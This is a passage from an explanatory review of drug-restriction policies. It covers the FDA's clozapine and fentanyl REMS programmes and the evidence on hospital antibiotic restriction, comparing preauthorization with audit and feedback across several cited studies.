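Some members accepted that a few patients might miss tests if the requirement were removed, but they considered this less dangerous than leaving severe schizophrenia untreated. The member who voted to keep the blood-count rule thought it was useful in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, provided that pharmacies could waive it for a patient who faced an absolute barrier to care. This seems a reasonable compromise on the medical evidence, but the FDA would have had to keep the whole reporting system running to cover a few months per patient.

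The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the clozapine monitoring programme on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). It still recommends the same schedule of blood tests, and the label still carries a boxed warning about neutropenia. ASCP, a society of clinical psychopharmacologists, told its members that a pharmacist may now dispense clozapine without knowing the patient's neutrophil count.

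So the FDA kept the test, which protects patients, but dropped the reporting used to check on doctors. It judged that the reporting did patients more harm than good. Nobody had measured the harm or the benefit well, but the reporting had visibly interrupted treatment, and 35 years of compulsory tests had made monitoring routine.

### Fast-acting fentanyl

Fast-acting fentanyl is an opioid that patients take as a lozenge, a spray or a tablet that dissolves in the mouth. The FDA approved it only for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. These patients have become tolerant to opioids, but in someone who hasn't, any dose can slow breathing enough to kill. Under the REMS, patients counted as tolerant if they had taken the equivalent of at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day for a week or longer.

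The programme began in March 2012. Doctors and pharmacists had to complete training, patients had to enrol and sign an agreement about the risks, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. The programme had no equivalent of clozapine's blood count. The best evidence about whether patients were tolerant came from insurance claims, which manufacturers analysed long after the patients had taken the drug.

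Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), obtained 4,877 pages of the programme's records through a freedom of information request. After a year, 87% of surveyed prescribers knew that this type of fentanyl was unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance. But the manufacturers examined claims for their fourth-year report and found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) lacked this tolerance. A year later, they reported shares between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

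Most prescribers therefore knew the rule, but a large share of patients did not meet its criteria, so more training was unlikely to solve the problem. The records show how the FDA responded to each report.

| Report | Finding | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Most surveyed prescribers knew the rule | Softened the doctor's declaration about tolerance |
| Year 2 | No improper prescribing detected | August 2014: asked manufacturers to track and sanction it |
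| Year 3 | No improper prescribing detected | August 2015: asked for an analysis of claims |
| Year 4 | 51% of patients not tolerant | November 2016: asked for a more detailed analysis |
| Year 5 | 34.6% to 55.4% not tolerant | December 2017: asked for the method to be validated, and found the programme was failing |

The change after the first year weakened the rule. Doctors had been signing the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". Manufacturers and some doctors complained that the tolerance requirements restricted clinical judgement, and the FDA replaced the statement with one in which doctors said only that they understood what tolerance meant. A doctor could then sign truthfully while prescribing to a patient who had never taken an opioid.

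The programme had a plan for dealing with doctors who broke the rules, including removal. The manufacturers, who earned money from the prescriptions, were responsible for carrying it out. They looked for violations in call-centre reports, the programme's database and similar sources, and found no prescriptions to patients without tolerance, even after their own claims analysis had identified thousands. Rollman and colleagues found no report of any doctor being removed for inappropriate prescribing. In December 2017 the FDA concluded that the programme "is not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives", but it still asked for more analysis.

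### Whether the fentanyl programme did any good

The programme had some effect. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined 99,601 prescriptions for these products under Medicare's drug insurance from 2010 to 2014. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by 22.5% (in relative terms) when the programme began, then fell by about 2% a month.

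This is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' 51%, but the two analyses defined tolerance differently. The manufacturers looked for a sufficient opioid dose in the seven days before the fentanyl prescription. Fleischman and colleagues accepted a sufficient average dose over any of several periods, some as long as 90 days, and counted only first prescriptions. Prescribing to patients without tolerance could have declined while remaining far too common.

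The programme did less to reserve the drug for people with cancer. Total prescriptions initially fell by 27%, but the fall was about the same for patients with and without cancer, so the restriction apparently deterred appropriate and inappropriate users alike. About a year later, prescribing began to rise towards its old level, although fewer doctors were prescribing the drug. The rise coincided with growing sales of one spray, Subsys, whose manufacturer reportedly helped doctors and patients with the programme's requirements. Over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year.

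The claims data could have protected patients if someone had used them to investigate individual doctors, or if pharmacists had checked a patient's recent opioid prescriptions before dispensing. *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (Psychiatric News, March 2019) reported that changes to the programme were planned. A pharmacy check would raise the same difficulty as with clozapine, since a cancer patient whose earlier opioids came from a hospital might have no record of them at the local pharmacy. Investigating the doctor is a safer response to a missing record because the patient can keep getting the drug in the meantime. However, it comes too late for a patient who was never opioid-tolerant.

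## What restriction does to drug use, resistance and patients

A hospital that restricts an antibiotic usually wants doctors to use less of it and prescribe it more appropriately, resistant bacteria to become rarer, and patients to do at least as well as before. Many studies measure only one or two of these four results, and one can improve without the others. The fentanyl programme, for example, reduced prescribing to cancer patients as well as to others.

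There is good evidence that restricting antibiotics changes what doctors prescribe. The evidence that it doesn't harm patients is fairly good, though much of it comes from programmes that advise doctors without restricting them. The evidence on resistance is poor, even though limiting resistance is the main reason for many of the rules.

### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* in 2017. The review covers 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials. It includes every kind of measure meant to improve antibiotic prescribing in hospitals, so only part of it concerns restriction. The last column of the table gives the reviewers' grade for how far they trust each result.

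| Outcome | Studies | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated according to antibiotic policy | 29 trials | Rose from 43% to 58% | High |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 14 trials | Fell by 1.95 days from 11 days | High |
| Deaths | 28 trials | 11% with or without the measures | Moderate |
| Length of hospital stay | 15 trials | Fell by 1.12 days | Moderate |
| *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on | 7 studies | Median fall of 48.6% | Very low |
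| Resistant gram-negative bacteria | 11 studies | Median fall of 12.9% | Very low |
| Resistant gram-positive bacteria | 9 studies | Median fall of 19.3% | Very low |

Gram-negative and gram-positive bacteria are two broad groups that laboratories tell apart with a stain. The figures for all three kinds of bacteria come from non-randomised studies, as Davey, Marwick and colleagues explain in a summary of the review for Scotland's Chief Scientist Office. The results also varied widely around the medians. In about a quarter of the studies of resistant gram-negative bacteria, they became at least 25% more common.

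The review divides the measures into two types. Restriction uses rules to reduce a doctor's opportunity to prescribe badly, and enablement makes it easier to prescribe well, for instance through advice or feedback. Both were associated with better compliance with antibiotic policy. Restriction worked better when combined with enablement, so a hospital that requires approval for a drug can probably get more from the rule if the person who handles requests also explains and advises. Only 13 of the 29 time-series studies of restrictive measures included any enablement.

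The 29 trials in the first row of the table mostly tested enablement. The evidence that restriction works comes more from the non-randomised studies, although Cochrane still rates the finding that restriction improves compliance as high-certainty. The reviewers thought that further trials of stewardship against no stewardship were unlikely to change their conclusions. They asked instead for research on the unintended consequences of restriction.

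### How far use of the drug falls

In 2010 Ohio State University's 1,229-bed medical center replaced the carbapenem antibiotic imipenem with a newer one, doripenem. Doctors had been able to prescribe imipenem without approval, although the hospital had written criteria for its use and its stewardship team reviewed orders daily. The hospital required approval for doripenem between 8am and 10pm. *Impact of formulary restriction with prior authorization by an antimicrobial stewardship program* (Reed, Stevenson and colleagues, 2013) compared the two drugs over ten months. Doctors gave 11 days of doripenem for every 1,000 days that patients spent in the hospital, compared with 27 days of imipenem before the change.

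The team approved 91% of the 328 requests it recorded in the first seven months. Refusals alone can't explain a fall of more than half, so some doctors presumably chose another drug once they knew they would have to justify this one. A rule can therefore have a large effect even when most requests are approved. The hospital's large effort to teach doctors the criteria may also account for part of the fall. Doripenem was new to the hospital, and doctors may have been slower to prescribe it under any rule, which weakens the comparison.

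*Can't keep it SECRET* has a better comparison because it includes hospitals that did not introduce the rule. It covers five adult hospitals in one health system and compares February to April 2020 with the same months in 2022. At the hospital where doctors had to meet criteria and get approval, carbapenem orders fell from 246 to 61. At the hospitals without the rule, they fell from 333 to 279, a change that could be due to chance. Whatever caused that smaller drop is unlikely to explain a drop of three-quarters at the hospital with the rule. However, the first period includes the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have affected some of the hospitals more than others.

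A hospital-wide total can hide wards where restriction made no difference. *The effectiveness of formulary restriction and preauthorization at an academic medical center* (Kirk, Pierce and colleagues, 2019) examined individual units over five years. According to *Formulary restriction, preauthorization can help reduce restricted antibiotic use* (Becker's Hospital Review), use of restricted drugs fell significantly in two of seven medical units and one of four paediatric units, but rose significantly in one of four surgical units.

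The other 11 of the 15 units showed no clear trend in either direction. This may be partly because a single ward uses so little of a restricted drug that a few very sick patients can hide a moderate fall in use. The rise in the surgical unit may be due to chance, since 15 tests at the usual threshold of statistical significance would produce slightly less than one false trend on average. Even so, the results don't fit a rule that works strongly and evenly across a hospital.

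### Trends that were there already

Reed and colleagues compared one period with another, which is the most common design in research on restriction. This design can give badly wrong results when use is already changing. Suppose doctors give 40 days of a drug per 1,000 patient days in January, and use falls by one day each month for two years. The hospital introduces a rule after the first year, and the rule has no effect. Average use is 34.5 days in the first year and 22.5 in the second, so a before-and-after study would attribute a fall of about a third to the rule.

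An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by using many measurements on each side of the change. The researcher fits a line such as:

use = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Here t is the month, T is the month when the rule begins, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, and b is the trend before the rule. The rule's apparent effect is described by c, the sudden jump when it begins, and d, the change in slope afterwards. In the invented example, b is −1 and c and d are zero.

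In October 2018, Yokohama City University Hospital in Japan issued a list of recommended carbapenems, with meropenem as first choice and doripenem as a second choice. Doctors saw the list on screen when they entered a prescription. Nobody had to approve their orders, so this was much milder than preauthorization. Okamura, Katagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hospital formulary intervention on carbapenem use*, found that doripenem's share of carbapenem courses fell from 10.8% to 4.9%. In gastrointestinal surgery, where doctors had used doripenem most, doripenem courses fell from 102 to 19.

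But doripenem use had been falling before the list appeared. The time-series model separated this decline from the effect of the list and still showed a further drop in October 2018. The model allowed for a sudden drop but not for a change in slope, so if the earlier decline had been speeding up, the estimated effect of the list could include some of that decline. The evidence that the list reduced use is reasonable, but the fall from 10.8% to 4.9% overstates its effect.

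A time series cannot separate the effects of changes made at the same time. If a hospital starts a hand-washing campaign in the same month as a restriction, the trend changes at the same point whichever of them is responsible. Comparison with a hospital that did not change its rules can help. Boel, Andreasen and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of antibiotic restriction on resistance levels of Escherichia coli*, compared a Danish hospital that restricted cephalosporins and fluoroquinolones with one that did not. They tracked resistance in *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that often causes urinary infections. After the restriction, resistance to the cephalosporin cefuroxime changed from rising to falling only at the hospital that imposed it, which is fairly persuasive evidence that the restriction had an effect. Resistance to ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, also began to fall there, but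 its rise slowed at the comparison hospital too, so something besides the restriction probably contributed.

Hospitals also tend to tighten their rules during outbreaks, when resistance is unusually high and may be about to fall anyway. A hospital whose new rule achieved nothing has little reason to publish the result, and no statistical method applied to the published studies can recover the unpublished ones.

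### Whether prescribing becomes more appropriate

A drop in drug use doesn't show which prescriptions were cut. Finding out requires reading patients' records and comparing each prescription with a standard. Most of Cochrane's evidence uses hospital policy as the standard, and 42% of patients in the trials still received treatment that didn't follow it with the measures in place.

Policy is an imperfect standard, as Ohio State's records show. Only 44% of the doripenem requests met the criteria that the hospital had approved in advance. The team approved 91% of all requests, so at least 47% of all requests were approved without meeting the criteria. Either the approvers were too generous or the criteria were too narrow. Several of the requests were for patients with a fever and very few white blood cells who were getting worse on other treatment, and the hospital later expanded the criteria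 to include them.

*Targeting antimicrobial restriction* gives an idea of how many poor prescriptions remain under an established system. Pharmacists in the Salzburg hospitals reviewed 3,897 prescriptions for restricted drugs in 2022 before supplying them, and found a problem with 11.7%. In 124 cases, about 3% of the total, the patient had no clear need for the drug. Doctors accepted 82.7% of the changes the pharmacists proposed. The study has no comparison with a period or a hospital without restriction, so it can't show how much restriction improved prescribing. Doctors who expected a review may already have dropped their weakest requests.

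### Resistance

In the 1990s an urban county teaching hospital in the United States began requiring approval for selected injectable drugs, including ceftazidime and ciprofloxacin. White, Atmar and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of requiring prior authorization for selected antimicrobials*, found that spending on all injectable antimicrobials fell by 32%. Bacteria from the hospital's patients became easier to kill with quinolones and with beta-lactams, a family that includes penicillins, cephalosporins and carbapenems. The improvement was large in intensive care and smaller on other wards, with little change among outpatients.

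This gradient makes the study more convincing than a plain before-and-after comparison. Outpatients seldom receive injectable antibiotics, so the rule should have affected them least. If resistance had been falling across the whole city, it should have fallen in outpatients' bacteria too. The hospital also had not changed its infection control. A change in the kind of patients it admitted could still have produced the same pattern, and a fall in spending may partly reflect cheaper drugs.

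Later studies are less consistent. Chatzopoulou and Reynolds (2020), in *Role of antimicrobial restrictions in bacterial resistance control*, screened 5,555 papers and found 29 usable studies of whether restriction reduces resistance in hospitals. None was randomised, 20 were simple before-and-after studies, and only six were interrupted time series. Most consistently, resistance to cephalosporins fell when hospitals restricted the broad-spectrum ones and used penicillin combinations instead. Restricting fluoroquinolones also looked useful.

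Attempts to protect the stronger carbapenems did worse. Three hospitals required approval for these drugs and steered doctors towards ertapenem, a carbapenem with no useful activity against certain hardy hospital bacteria, which was therefore expected to put less pressure on them to become resistant. In all three hospitals, carbapenem resistance in those bacteria stayed the same or got worse. One of the bacteria, *Acinetobacter baumannii*, can survive for long periods on hospital surfaces, so Chatzopoulou and Reynolds suspect that the hospitals also needed better infection control.

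Nearly eliminating the use of a drug can still fail to reduce resistance to it. Reed and colleagues describe a neonatal intensive care unit that cut its use of ceftazidime by 96%. Over the same period, ceftazidime-resistant bacteria rose slightly, from 1.57 to 2.16 isolates per 100 patient days.

Two American hospitals restricted antibiotics and had opposite results with vancomycin-resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that can cause serious infections in weak patients. At one, the share of patients carrying them fell from 47% to 15% after the hospital restricted vancomycin, clindamycin and the newer cephalosporins. The other restricted the same drugs except clindamycin. Over ten years its use of the newer cephalosporins fell by 85.8%, while vancomycin use dipped and returned to its old level. The prevalence of resistant enterococci rose from 17.4% to 29.6%. Chatzopoulou and Reynolds think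 clindamycin might explain the difference. Enterococci are naturally resistant to it, so each course removes competing bacteria, and resistance at the second hospital was higher in years when doctors used more of it.

### Displacement

When a hospital restricts the usual drug for a serious infection, patients still need treatment, so doctors often switch to an unrestricted drug. This shift is called displacement, and it favors bacteria that are resistant to the substitute.

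The best-known case began with an outbreak of *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and bloodstream infections, that was resistant to most cephalosporins, a class of antibiotics. *Class Restriction of Cephalosporin Use to Control Total Cephalosporin Resistance* (Rahal, Urban and colleagues, 1998) describes how an American hospital responded by restricting almost all use of the class. The resistant *Klebsiella* became significantly less common within a year. But doctors used more imipenem, another antibiotic, according to *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance* (1998), a commentary on the study. Rahal and colleagues recorded a 68.7% increase across the medical center in imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another common cause of hospital infections.

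Both results occurred because heavy use of a drug favours bacteria that resist it. Many resistant strains of *Klebsiella* make an enzyme that destroys cephalosporins but leaves carbapenems such as imipenem intact, so heavy use of cephalosporins had favoured these strains. Heavier use of imipenem then favoured resistant *Pseudomonas*. J. P. Burke's editorial in the same issue of the journal compared the process to squeezing a balloon, a phrase that is still used.

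Chatzopoulou and Reynolds list imipenem among the drugs that needed approval at this hospital, with an exemption for the first 72 hours in intensive care. The increase therefore can't all have come from doctors who avoided the approval system. Some of it probably came from approved requests, because imipenem was a sensible choice for a patient who might have resistant *Klebsiella*. An approver who judges each request on its merits can miss such an increase, because it shows up only in the totals.

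Rahal and colleagues did not consider the policy a failure. All but one of the imipenem-resistant isolates remained susceptible to other antibiotics, and the hospital had fewer bacteria that resisted several drugs. On those figures, the exchange was probably worth making in the short run. It looks worse over a longer period, since doctors rely on carbapenems when other drugs fail.

Displacement is sometimes the purpose of a rule. One hospital, described in the conference abstract *Impact of antimicrobial restriction program on antimicrobial agents usage*, restricted six groups of drugs from 2006. Use is in defined daily doses, a standard unit that makes different drugs comparable:

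| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Third-generation cephalosporins | 34,531 | 22,772 |
| Quinolones | 25,521 | 9,662 |
| Aminoglycosides | 4,557 | 2,688 |
| Penicillins | 4,500 | 34,034 |
| First-generation cephalosporins | 4,166 | 15,194 |

Use of the three restricted classes in the table fell by about 29,500 doses, while use of the two unrestricted classes rose by about 40,600. The shift was beneficial if the extra penicillins were mostly older drugs that act on few kinds of bacteria, but the benefit is much less certain if they were mostly broad-spectrum combinations such as piperacillin/tazobactam. The total for the class doesn't show which kind accounted for the increase.

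A hospital can detect harmful displacement only if it measures more than the drug it restricted. In the 1998 case, a team that counted only cephalosporins and *Klebsiella* would have reported a complete success. Many of the teams in Chatzopoulou and Reynolds's review did not record resistance to the substitutes, and some did not name the substitutes. One team that did record it had replaced ceftriaxone with ampicillin/sulbactam, with or without gentamicin, and found that *Klebsiella* resistant to ampicillin/sulbactam became more common.

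Figures from a single ward can miss the effect as well, because patients carry bacteria from one part of the hospital to another. In one study in the review, a hospital set strict targets for antibiotic use and fined departments that missed them. Fewer patients then arrived in the intensive care unit with bacteria resistant to many drugs. The decline was linked to antibiotic use across the hospital but had no clear link to use in that unit.

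Hospitals disagree about which antibiotics can safely replace the ones they restrict. Some restricted cephalosporins and recommended fluoroquinolones or piperacillin/tazobactam, while others restricted the drugs the first group recommended. Both choices could be right because local bacteria differ, but Chatzopoulou and Reynolds found that few of the teams gave much justification for their choice.

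### Patients

The trials in Cochrane's review, which included 15,827 patients, suggest that stewardship doesn't increase deaths. The plausible range for the difference ran from one fewer death per 100 patients to no difference. Patients in the stewardship groups also went home about a day earlier. However, if these trials mostly tested advice and feedback, as the ones on compliance did, they are better evidence that hospitals can safely use fewer antibiotics than that they can safely require doctors to get approval first. An approval rule can delay a first dose, which advice given after treatment begins can't do. Seven studies in the review raised concerns about such delays or about damaged trust between specialists and ward doctors, though the reviewers had low confidence in this evidence.

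White and colleagues tested whether an approval rule harmed patients with gram-negative bacteria in the blood. Overall survival did not change after the rule began, and the median times from the first positive blood culture to a suitable antibiotic and to discharge did not change either. The evidence is useful because a delay would hurt these patients more than most. But it comes from one hospital, and a study of that size could easily miss a small increase in deaths.

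The Yokohama study compared 97 patients with abdominal infections before the new list with 97 similar patients afterwards. Treatment was effective in 79.4% of the first group and 86.6% of the second. Okamura and colleagues counted treatment as effective if the patient showed at least two of five signs of recovery, such as a normal temperature, within 14 days or by the end of treatment, whichever came first. They had decided in advance that a fall of up to 10 percentage points in the success rate would be acceptable, and the confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than 4.5 points.

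But only seven patients in the first group and one in the second had received doripenem, the drug the list was meant to discourage. Between the same two groups, the number who received a cephalosporin combined with an enzyme blocker rose from 11 to 46, while the number on any carbapenem fell from 32 to 11. The study therefore suggests that patients did well while the hospital moved away from carbapenems in general, which its stewardship team had been encouraging for years. It provides very little evidence on whether replacing doripenem was safe, and it did not measure whether bacteria became resistant to the combination that replaced the carbapenems.

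All these studies followed patients who were in hospital at the time, so any claim that restriction benefits future patients depends on the resistance figures, which are the weakest part of the evidence.

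## Approval before use or review afterwards

A hospital that restricts a drug has to decide when someone will check the order. Checking before the first dose can stop a bad prescription entirely, but it makes every patient wait, including those whose doctors chose well. Checking on the third day delays nobody, though by then the patient has already had several doses.

### What each check can still prevent

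Under preauthorization, the approver can prevent the whole course of a restricted drug. The approver can also correct the doctor's first choice, which influences the rest of the treatment, according to Guideline Central. But the approver has to decide with little information, because a laboratory usually needs a day or more to grow bacteria from a patient's blood, and longer to find out which drugs kill them.

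If the first dose needs no approval, the doctor can start treatment at once and seek approval to continue. The approver can't prevent that dose but can still prevent most of the course. Audit and feedback often comes on the second or third day. By then, laboratory results may show that a narrower drug would work or that the patient doesn't need an antibiotic. The reviewer can only advise, so a doctor who disagrees can continue the drug.

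A hospital that switches from preauthorization to audit therefore delays its check and also gives up the power to refuse. A study of such a switch can't easily separate the effects of these two changes.

*Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* lists further drawbacks. Preauthorization affects only the restricted drugs, while audit takes a lot of staff time and its benefits are slower to appear.

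Whether approval is worth the wait depends partly on what share of orders are bad. If an approver would rightly stop one order in five, preauthorization delays four good orders for each bad one it stops. It is then worthwhile only if stopping the bad order does more good than delaying the four good ones does harm. An hour's wait does almost no harm to a patient with a mild infection, but it could be dangerous for someone in septic shock.

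### How much approval delays urgent doses

In 2005 and 2006, Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore required approval for restricted antibiotics between 8am and 10pm. At night, doctors could give the first dose without it. Winters, Thiemann and Brotman (2010), in *Impact of a restrictive antimicrobial policy on the process and timing of antimicrobial administration*, used this difference to measure how much approval delayed doses. They counted the late doses among 3,251 urgent orders for 24 intravenous drugs, one order per patient.

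| Urgent orders | More than 1 hour late | More than 2 hours late |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted drug, day (approval needed) | 46.1% | 24.0% |
| Restricted drug, night (first dose exempt) | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Unrestricted drug, day | 36.4% | 15.1% |
| Unrestricted drug, night | 36.6% | 14.3% |

The times start when the doctor entered the order. Unrestricted drugs took about as long by day as by night, so a busier daytime pharmacy is unlikely to explain the slower delivery of restricted ones. After allowing for the small day–night difference in unrestricted drugs, approval seems to have delayed about 7 or 8 in every 100 urgent orders beyond one hour, and about 7 beyond two hours. Most late doses had some other cause, since more than a third of the unrestricted drugs were also late.

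The worst delays may be missing from these figures. Winters, Thiemann and Brotman left out 86 orders recorded outside a four-hour window, and the intensive care units did not yet use the ordering system that supplied the data. They also did not know whether any patient was harmed or how many of the "urgent" orders were truly urgent. White and colleagues found no such delay in patients with bloodstream infections, but they measured from a positive blood culture. The Johns Hopkins team measured from the doctor's order, often before any culture result existed, so the two results are compatible.

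Doctors at Johns Hopkins got approval by telephone or by faxing a form, not through the ordering software. A hospital that sends requests through its software might lose less time. Winters, Thiemann and Brotman wanted to keep approval but suggested letting the first dose of any urgent antibiotic go ahead without it, as Johns Hopkins already did at night.

### A trial of both methods at one hospital

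Tamma and colleagues (2017) later compared preauthorization with audit at the same hospital, in a trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Two teams of doctors on the general medical wards worked under preauthorization for four months while two others worked under audit, and then the teams swapped. About 2,700 patients were admitted under each method, and a little over a quarter of them received antibiotics.

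Antibiotic use fell under audit in both pairs of teams and stayed about level under preauthorization. It fell faster in the teams that began with audit, then stopped falling when they moved to preauthorization. But infectious disease specialists also judged whether each patient's treatment followed the hospital's guidelines, and neither method was consistently better on that measure.

| Treatment that did not follow guidelines | Day 1 | Day 3 |
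|---|---|---|
| Preauthorization | 34% | 41% |
| Audit and feedback | 57% | 36% |

Preauthorization produced much better first choices. By the third day, treatment was better under audit, but by only five percentage points. Treatment under preauthorization had become somewhat worse, perhaps because a broad antibiotic that was sensible on the first day was no longer needed once the laboratory results arrived, and nobody reviewed the prescription.

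The fall in use favours audit, but a hospital that cares most about the first day of treatment could reasonably prefer preauthorization. The trial had only four teams. Audit may also have had more prescriptions to improve, since preauthorization generally applies to particular drugs and audit can cover every antibiotic, as NEJM Journal Watch points out.

### A hospital that switched from approval to audit

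Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, got nearly the opposite result. Until May 2009 their hospital at the University of Pennsylvania relied on preauthorization alone. It then released many antibiotics from restriction and began to audit prescriptions for cefepime, piperacillin/tazobactam and vancomycin. Mehta and colleagues compared the two years before the change with the two years after it, covering 55,336 patients.

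Before the switch, total antibiotic use was falling each month by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient days. The switch was associated with a change of +9.65 in that monthly trend, which means the decline nearly stopped. Patients also stayed in hospital longer afterwards.

The second number measures a change in trend, not a steep rise in use. *Antimicrobial stewardship implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Elshenawy, Umaru and colleagues, 2023) reports that use of broad-spectrum drugs against gram-negative bacteria fell by 4.00 days a month before the switch and rose by 0.80 days a month after it, a change of 4.80. Similarly, total use fell fast before the switch and was roughly level after it.

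Some levelling off was likely in any case. A monthly fall of 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient days adds up to 234 over two years, and no hospital can keep that up for long. However, Elshenawy and colleagues report that use of the broad-spectrum drugs that still needed approval kept falling after the switch. If the whole hospital had reached the limit of what it could cut, or had begun admitting sicker patients, use of those drugs should have levelled off too. It is therefore fairly likely that dropping approval had a real effect.

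It is less clear that audit was to blame. The hospital did not audit most of the released drugs, so for those it removed the approval requirement without replacing it. But use also increased for cefepime, piperacillin/tazobactam and vancomycin, which the hospital did audit. Audit, at least as this hospital ran it, restrained doctors less than the approval requirement had. The Johns Hopkins trial included patients on any antibiotic, which may be part of the reason audit did better there.

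### Community hospitals

Preauthorization needs someone qualified to answer requests, and many smaller hospitals have no such person. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, planned to compare strict preauthorization with audit at four hospitals in North Carolina. Two of the four had no infectious disease doctor, and a third had one for only one day a week.

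The hospitals turned down strict preauthorization before the trial began. Their leaders were unwilling to adopt it without specialists available at all times, and they believed that doctors did not want restrictions. Anderson and colleagues therefore let doctors give the first dose without approval. On weekdays, a trained pharmacist then had to approve further doses of vancomycin, piperacillin/tazobactam or certain carbapenems. Under the second method, audit, the pharmacist reviewed prescriptions for the same drugs after about 72 hours. Each of the four hospitals used both methods for six months each, two starting with approval and two with audit.

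| | Free first dose | Audit and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions reviewed | 1,456 | 1,236 |
| Laboratory cultures available at review | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Antibiotic judged inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Advice to stop or use a narrower drug | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Advice to change the dose | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| Doctor followed all of the advice | 64.1% | 53.5% |
| Days of therapy per 1,000 patient days, against a year earlier | +4.4 | −40.1 |

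Pharmacists judged twice as many prescriptions inappropriate under audit, but doctors may not have been prescribing worse. The same prescription can be reasonable on the first day and unnecessary on the third, if cultures have not found the suspected bacteria. Nobody checked the pharmacists' judgements, either.

According to Guideline Central, doctors accept advice more readily under audit because the reviewer has more clinical data. Here they accepted it less often, probably because the advice was different. A doctor may find it easier to correct a dose than to stop a drug the patient seems to be doing well on.

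Use fell by about 4% under audit, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The estimate for the free first dose was too imprecise to rule out either a similar fall or a rise, so the trial is only weak evidence that audit reduced use more. Pharmacists reached only 31.3% of eligible admissions because they had other work. Under the free first dose, doctors rejected the advice outright in about a fifth of cases, which suggests that pharmacists seldom used their power to refuse. In effect, Anderson and colleagues compared early advice with later, better-informed advice.

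### Dropping approval altogether

Hospitals in Calgary stopped requiring approval in May 2022, when they adopted a new electronic record and the province standardised its rules. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) compared antibiotic prescribing in the two years before the change with the eight months after. One control was Edmonton's hospitals, which did not require approval. The other was cefepime, used to check for changes in prescribing at the Calgary hospitals that were unrelated to the rule.

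Overall use of the formerly restricted drugs drifted upwards, but the increase was not statistically significant. Linezolid use began to rise, while imipenem and daptomycin use began to fall. None of these changes remained significant after Zeggil and colleagues took the controls into account.

In early 2023, stewardship pharmacists began auditing these drugs. They reviewed 133 patients in four weeks and thought only 13 (9.8%) needed a change of treatment. That is far below the 41% in North Carolina, though the Calgary audit excluded patients in intensive care and those already seeing an infectious disease specialist. Calgary's doctors may have kept the habits they learned during years of required approval, in which case eight months would be too short to see them fade. The data also record stock moving from the pharmacy to the wards, which only roughly measures what patients received.

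Zeggil and colleagues cite a study with a different result elsewhere. In Jang and colleagues (2021), use rose as soon as the approval requirement ended, by 41 days of therapy per 1,000 patient days on ordinary wards and by 391 in intensive care. The effect of dropping an approval rule probably depends on how much use the rule was preventing, and a hospital may not know that until it drops the rule.

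### A day's supply without approval

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, which has 1,158 beds, replaced strict preauthorization with a compromise in September 2019. Any doctor could place a provisional order for up to 24 hours of certain restricted drugs without prior approval. Anything longer required a separate order from an infectious disease prescriber. The stewardship team was notified of every provisional order and reviewed it within a day.

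*Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* (Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) examined 149 orders from the first eight months. Of the 43 provisional orders that no specialist continued, 72% met the hospital's criteria for the drug. All the provisional orders that a specialist renewed met the criteria, as did 97% of the 38 orders that specialists started themselves.

The 72% compliance rate makes the problem look worse than it was, because much of the shortfall came from ampicillin/sulbactam, which the hospital restricted only during a national shortage. Doctors kept using it to prevent infection after surgery, which the shortage rules did not allow, and only 46% of its provisional orders met the criteria. More than half of the 43 orders were for intravenous acyclovir, an antiviral also in short supply, and 83% of those complied. These results therefore tell us little about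 how doctors would use a last-resort antibiotic if they could order a day's supply without prior approval. The hospital found no sign that teams were repeating provisional orders to avoid the specialists.

The compromise removed the wait before the first dose but created one before a later dose. Of 34 patients who moved from a provisional order to a specialist's order, eight (24%) got their next dose at least 90 minutes late. Their median delay was 252 minutes, and the longest was almost 11 hours. Two of the eight had an unrelated reason, such as a lost intravenous line, which leaves six (18% of the 34) with no recorded explanation.

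Smith and colleagues cite a study in which a third of patients with sepsis had a major delay before their second dose, so late second doses are common in hospitals anyway. They had no figures from the hospital's earlier, stricter system for comparison. Doctors know less about the harm from a late second dose than from a late first one. Still, a four-hour gap in treatment for a serious infection is worth preventing. A warning before the supply runs out, like the reminder Western Health's software gives at 48 hours, might help.

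Duke University Hospital in North Carolina required approval around the clock for meropenem and for micafungin, an antifungal, until it began letting doctors start either drug without approval between 11pm and 7am. In *Effect of Loosening Overnight Restrictions on Antimicrobial Starts*, Yarrington, Wrenn and colleagues counted 1,728 new starts over 61 weeks spanning the change.

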